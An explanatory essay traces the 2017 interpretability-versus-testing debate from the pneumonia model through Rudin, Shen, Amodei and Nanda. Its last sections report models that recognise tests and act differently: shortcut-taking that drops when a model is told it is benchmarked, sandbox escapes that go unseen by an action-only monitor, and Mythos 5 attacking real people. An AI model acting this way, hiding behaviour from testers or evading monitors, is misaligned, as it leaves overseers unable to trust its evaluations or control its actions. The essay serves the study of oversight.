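There is little information about Simard's views. NLP News links to a Microsoft article about efforts by Simard, Hanna Wallach and Kate Crawford to reduce bias in machine learning models. Someone trying to reduce bias might well want to see what a model has learned from its data.

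Weinberger was working on calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. He co-wrote *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017), which tested networks that classify images and documents and found that modern ones were poorly calibrated, while those of a decade earlier had not been. The networks' depth, their width and some details of training affected calibration. The paper also compared ways of correcting the confidence scores after training.

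Weinberger also seems to have spoken on this at the symposium. hindupuravinash lists the talk "The (hidden) Cost of Calibration" under Schölkopf's name, but the slide file has Weinberger's name on it.

Calibration appeals to people who want to use black boxes safely, because they can measure and correct it without looking inside the model. Checking calibration would not have exposed the asthma problem, because a model that reproduces the misleading death rates in the records is perfectly calibrated on them.

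Researchers can also measure some kinds of fairness without looking inside a model. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan et al., 2017), also co-written by Weinberger, showed that a calibrated model can equalize only one kind of error between groups, such as the share of true cases it misses. Someone still has to decide which error matters most, even with an interpretable model or better tests.

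### The pneumonia model in a clinical trial

The pneumonia case is a good test of both arguments because the dangerous model would have scored better on held-out data. A prospective trial could have revealed the danger, but it is unclear how much the trial would have cost.

The invented group of hospitals again has 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. The hospitals randomly assign half the patients to ordinary care. For the other half, they follow a model that has learned the asthma pattern and sends home all the asthmatics and nobody else. As before, 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% die at home, while 11% of the other patients die in either group.

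| Deaths (invented numbers) | Ordinary care | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Among 500 asthmatics | 25 | 100 |
| Among 4,500 other patients | 495 | 495 |
| Total among 5,000 patients | 520 (10.4%) | 595 (11.9%) |

The trial reveals the fault, but 75 more people die than would have died under ordinary care. The overall result is still not very clear, because the gap of 1.5 percentage points is about 2.4 times its standard error, only a little above the usual threshold of about two.

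A safety board that knew to watch the asthmatics could stop the trial much sooner. After 1,000 patients, with 50 asthmatics in each group, it would expect ten deaths among the asthmatics sent home and two or three among those in intensive care. That difference would be about as strong a signal as the full trial's overall result, and it would appear after seven or eight extra deaths instead of 75. A real board that checked the results repeatedly would need stronger evidence at each check to avoid false alarms. Anyone who had read the model would know to watch the asthmatics, and ideally would have fixed the model instead of starting the trial.

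The board could get some of this benefit without reading the model, by running the model on both groups and comparing only the patients it would send home. In the invented example, these are exactly the asthmatics. A real model would also send home many people who are at low risk, and their good results would partly hide the deaths.

Testing in stages helps less with a pneumonia model than with a drug, because the model has no animal stage. The closest equivalent is a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions about new patients but doctors do not see the predictions. The asthmatics would still get intensive care and do well, so the model would pass. Its fault would not cause harm or show up in the results until someone acted on its advice.

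Doctors could also overrule the model. Cooper and colleagues had proposed randomizing which doctors saw its advice, and most would presumably have kept an asthmatic in the hospital whatever the model recommended. Fewer patients would die in such a trial, but it would test the doctors and the model together. The model might pass because the doctors ignored its worst advice, then cause harm in a hospital that relied on it more.

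A randomized trial can also reveal such a fault, so Caruana's side cannot claim that only a readable model can. They also have to admit that whether a fault is noticed depends on who reads the model. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the risk score will object at once, but may accept an equally dangerous curve that looks plausible. The curves also don't show how many patients a model will save or kill.

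LeCun's side has to admit that "careful testing" means far more than a good held-out score. For this model, it means an experiment on patients, some of whom may die from a mistake that a doctor could have spotted by reading the model. That is a strong practical reason to read the model first, even if doing so is not strictly necessary.

### LeCun's answer to the "alchemy" talk

LeCun had already argued publicly with Ali Rahimi of Google that week. Accepting the conference's Test of Time award, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he noted that alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought machine learning similarly got results from methods its practitioners did not understand. Since these systems were entering health care and public debate, he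 wanted them to rest on rigorous knowledge.

LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. LeCun thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

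Neural networks often worked in practice, but there was no guarantee that training would reach a good solution. LeCun also complained that researchers had therefore abandoned them for more than ten years in favor of methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. He agreed that the field needed better understanding and was co-organizing a workshop on the theory of deep learning for the following February, but he objected to setting aside methods that work until there was a theory to explain them.

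In a reply milder than his talk, Rahimi said he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help people learn. LeCun liked the idea but doubted that neural networks would always allow simple theorems. David Abel, a doctoral student whose notes appear in KDnuggets' *NIPS 2017 Key Points & Summary Notes* (2017), found that most people he talked to at the conference supported Rahimi. Abel took the talk as a call more for rigor, including better experiments, than for theory.

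LeCun's position in the interpretability debate fits this history of inventions, but the history does not address Caruana's concern. Rahimi was asking why training methods work, while Caruana wanted to know what a particular model had learned. Statisticians thoroughly understood the theory of logistic regression in the 1990s, but the pneumonia team still had to read their model's weights to find out what it had learned about asthma.

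The examples also concern invention, where LeCun is most persuasive. It would have been foolish to forbid work on steam engines until someone had discovered thermodynamics. Caruana's argument was about a different problem, which is more like deciding whether a particular engine is safe to run near people.

### Necessary for what?

Much of the disagreement depends on how widely the motion applies. If it means that every use of machine learning needs interpretability, the postal code example from Doshi-Velez and Kim shows that it is false. Caruana's published claims are narrower than the motion. In the abstract of the "Friends Don't Let Friends" talk, Caruana says that understanding and editing a model matters in "mission-critical applications such as healthcare".

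Simpson thought the need for interpretability depends on how hard it is to get new data. He thought that people who cannot interpret a model have no chance of checking whether its predictions make sense, but he said this view came from his own work, where getting new data required money or human suffering. He saw no reason to want interpretability for a game such as Go, where a computer can generate nearly unlimited data for free. This distinction helps show where LeCun's advice is easy to follow. The makers of a Go program can let it lose a million games while they look for its weaknesses, but a hospital cannot test a triage model that way.

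The two sides disagree mainly about high-stakes uses, where the need for interpretability depends on which tests are available. If developers can run a randomized trial, monitor the right patients and stop early, they may not need an interpretable model. If a trial would be unethical, too slow or too small to detect a rare harm, inspecting the model may be the only check left. The pneumonia team was close to that position because it had ruled out sending patients home at random.

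The motion could also be about research, and here the history of technology supports LeCun, because researchers plainly can make progress with models they do not understand. One attendee, a data scientist working in industry, thought the debaters had missed the problem of "research debt". *My NIPS write up* takes the term from Chris Olah and Shan Carter and compares it to messy code that works today but makes every later change harder. The attendee expected deep learning to stop improving much unless researchers did more than try random changes for small gains in accuracy. That prediction is about the pace of progress, and whether it is right does not depend on whether a black box should be allowed to treat patients.

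## What became of the two arguments, 2018 to 2026

The symposium's best-documented effect on later arguments came through its competition, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the credit-scoring company FICO announced on the day of the symposium. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later used one of the entries as evidence against black-box models. In later disputes about medical AI and large language models, people have repeated much of what Caruana and LeCun argued, but nobody seems to have traced those disputes back to the debate.

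### The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge

FICO released anonymized applications for home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against the value of their homes. Quartz reported that the credit lines ranged from $5,000 to $150,000, and that entrants had to predict the chance that a customer would miss a payment over 24 months. Google and five universities were partners.

FICO's older scoring methods provided a reason for every decision, such as too little time since the applicant last opened a line of credit. Deep learning did not, and FICO wrote that algorithms without explanations "cannot meet regulatory requirements". LeCun's argument for testing does not address this problem, because passing every test does not exempt a lender from a requirement to give reasons.

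Quartz described the task as building a more transparent algorithm, but *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) says that the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. That team was Rudin's, from Duke University.

The winners came from IBM, Duke and New York University. According to FICO, the evaluation considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not have the model's prediction, and how long they took to go through. IBM won first prize and Duke won a separate FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin's slides for *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* compare the two entries with the best black boxes:

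| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke: ten small scoring models feeding a final one | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Boosted decision trees (most accurate black box) | 73% | not given |
| Two-layer neural network (black box with the highest AUC) | not given | 0.80 |
| IBM: six questions | 71.8% | 0.62 |

On these figures, Duke's model tied with the black boxes. The data covered about 10,000 applicants, so even a test on all of them would leave a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on each accuracy figure. A tie was enough for Rudin's purpose because a lender would lose no accuracy by choosing the readable model. IBM's entry won first prize despite having by far the lowest AUC, so predictive performance was not the only criterion.

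### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. A post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10% of cases, and the user may not know which ones.

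An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, with a linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Audits that use "Distill-and-Compare" run a similar risk.

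Other explanations leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a network's answer, but they don't show how the network used those parts. In one of Rudin's examples, the map explaining why a picture might contain a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why it might contain a transverse flute.

Rudin's other objections concern how people use a score. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it. Complicated scores are also prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information (137, according to Rudin's later slides). If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 75% of forms will contain a mistake. Rudin says that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending about as accurately. With two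 inputs, only about 2% of forms would contain a mistake. This argument supports short models, not readable models in general, since a readable model with 137 inputs would have just as many typing errors.

Rudin called it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, especially for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). Many people accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and dropping false assumptions. Rudin allowed that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but had not come across such a task.

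Rudin's case is strong against relying on an explanation to justify a particular decision, but weaker against using explanations to look for faults, because an explanation that is sometimes wrong can still give people a good idea of where to look. For example, a post-hoc method exposed the model that recognized horses by a photographer's tag, and researchers can confirm such a fault by changing the pictures.

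### Images and language

Like the pneumonia result, the loan result does not settle the question for images or language. Each column in FICO's table already meant something to a lender, such as the number of months since an applicant's last delinquency. An image model must build its own features from pixels, and those features may not match any human concept. Rudin accepted that deep learning had large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability was much harder to define there.

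Rudin's answer was to build readable steps into the network. The slides describe a model that Alina Barnett, Rudin and others developed for breast X-rays, which compares a lesion with stored examples. It first predicts what the lesion's edges are like, then uses this to predict whether the lesion is malignant. A radiologist can therefore disagree with the description of the edges as well as the final answer. This works because radiologists already have a vocabulary for describing lesions. The equivalent steps are less clear for a system that writes software and answers legal questions.

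Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tried to extend the approach to language. They require that a model use concepts in the same sense as its users, that its output depend only on those concepts, and that it combine them in ways simple enough for a person to follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if every condition is clear. They report that language models built on these principles performed as well as equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. Their result is evidence that language doesn't require a black box. But matching an equivalent opaque model is much easier than matching the strongest commercial systems, whose developers still rely on networks that nobody can read in full.

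### The case for testing

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) defended a position close to LeCun's. Shen, who worked at the biotechnology company Genentech, argued that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model, and that being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient.

In Shen's account, trust always concerns a "contract", which specifies what a model should do and on what kind of data. The question is how likely the model is to meet the contract, given the evidence about its behavior. In simplified notation, this is

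$$P(S = 1 \mid \mathcal{B})$$

where $S = 1$ means that the model meets the contract and $\mathcal{B}$ is the evidence. If people have plenty of cases from the intended use, they can measure success directly. If they don't, they have to infer it from how the model behaves elsewhere. The pneumonia model belongs to this harder kind, because the records contained no asthmatics whom doctors had sent home.

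Being able to run the model at will would still have helped. The Pittsburgh researchers could have taken a patient's record, changed the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and run the neural network again. A fall in the predicted risk would have exposed the pattern without anyone reading the network's internal numbers. Changing each of the 46 findings in turn would have taken a modest number of runs per patient, although testing combinations would have taken many more. So Shen's argument holds up quite well on Caruana's own example. But a doctor would still have had to review the results and recognize that the one for asthma was dangerous, and a summary of such runs is itself a kind of post-hoc explanation.

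Shen also pointed out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients who at first check their pulse by hand gradually learn to rely on their pacemakers. He cited a warning from the medical literature that doctors who rejected every black box would have hardly any equipment left beyond a stethoscope. The comparison is imperfect because engineers understand pacemakers and electrocardiogram machines, even if doctors do not, while nobody understands a large neural network that well.

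Shen accepted that interpretability can reduce the data needed for testing and that it helps when people cannot say exactly what they want from a model. But people need some reason to trust the explanations, and a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong black box.

Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, argued that black boxes turn computer-aided medical decisions into automated ones, because doctors cannot follow the reasoning. However well the model performed in tests, a doctor who sees only the words "low risk" cannot tell whether it has already taken a patient's asthma into account, or whether the asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk. The doctor must therefore either accept the answer or ignore it.

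### Amodei's essay and the doubts about it

With large language models, the dispute moved from particular predictions to whether developers can show that a whole system is safe. These models handle so many tasks that nobody can list in advance the cases a test should cover.

In *The urgency of interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for looking inside AI models. He argued that developers cannot reliably predict or prevent harmful behavior in systems whose internal decisions they do not understand. He thought training might unintentionally produce a model that deceives people, and that such a model's outputs would be poor evidence of the deception. He also thought opacity was keeping AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, much as FICO had said of lending in 2017.

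Amodei's proposed remedy was mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what a trained network computes internally. Researchers had begun to identify "features", which correspond to concepts, and "circuits", the computations that connect them. Amodei hoped this would lead to something like an MRI scan for AI, but warned that models were improving faster than the methods for studying them. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* reports his goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

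Caruana's pneumonia GA2M was readable by design, and its curves were the model itself. Mechanistic interpretability instead starts with a trained black-box model and tries to work out what it does, so Rudin's warning about unfaithful explanations applies to it too.

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He thought people had noticed the flaws of black-box methods and then assumed interpretability would do better, without holding it to the same standard. He wanted developers to combine interpretability with other checks, such as staging situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

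Nanda did not think researchers should abandon the field. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that look for particular information in a model's internal activity. By December 2025, his team had changed direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models in favor of work whose usefulness it could test on current ones. In effect, he wanted interpretability to meet the kind of practical test that LeCun had wanted for models.

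### Models that suspect a test

The argument for testing assumes that a model will behave the same way in use as it does in a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it might be in a test, undermines this assumption. A language model may pick up clues that a situation is artificial and act differently as a result, which a drug in a clinical trial cannot do.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

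Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of real uses, but never when it considers that it might be in a test. If it considers this in 96% of test runs, testers will see the dangerous behavior in only 0.4% of runs and underestimate the risk by a factor of 25. The AISI figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior.

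There is some evidence that a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same statement had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, this comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

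OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and naming the wrong purpose made them worse. A model might treat a test as a measure of persistence and push past a warning that it would have followed in real use. This may also explain peralice's result, since the line added for Fable 5.2 stated what the benchmark measured.

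Testers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming every model is somewhat worse than it looks. They also cannot dismiss bad behavior because a model thought the situation was unreal. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

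More realistic tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and did little better than chance at telling these sessions from real use. But the four models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are older than Mythos 5.2. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

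Developers can also monitor a model while people use it, much as drugs are monitored after approval. AISI found that this is becoming harder too. It tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off in simulated sandboxes, which limit what a model can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only the model's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

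### What a look inside adds

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need access to models' internals as well as their outputs, because models may recognize when they are being tested. This is close to Caruana's argument that a good test score can hide a fault that inspection would reveal.

Researchers can already detect some suspicion that models do not express. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes a method that translates a model's internal state into words. The method found signs of unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would help with blackmail, the translation suggested that the model thought the scenario was designed to manipulate it, but its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

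Anthropic used readings of the model's internals in its safety assessment of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is more informative than a count of how often a model mentions tests, but it depends on the tools and the judge interpreting the readings correctly.

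It also leaves out how much worse or better the model would have behaved without the suspicion, which is what a regulator or customer would most want to know. One way to find out is steering, in which researchers push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. If they can suppress the model's sense of being tested, they can compare its results on the same test with and without it. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in an earlier Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. For Mythos 5.2, cheema found that Anthropic had published little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.
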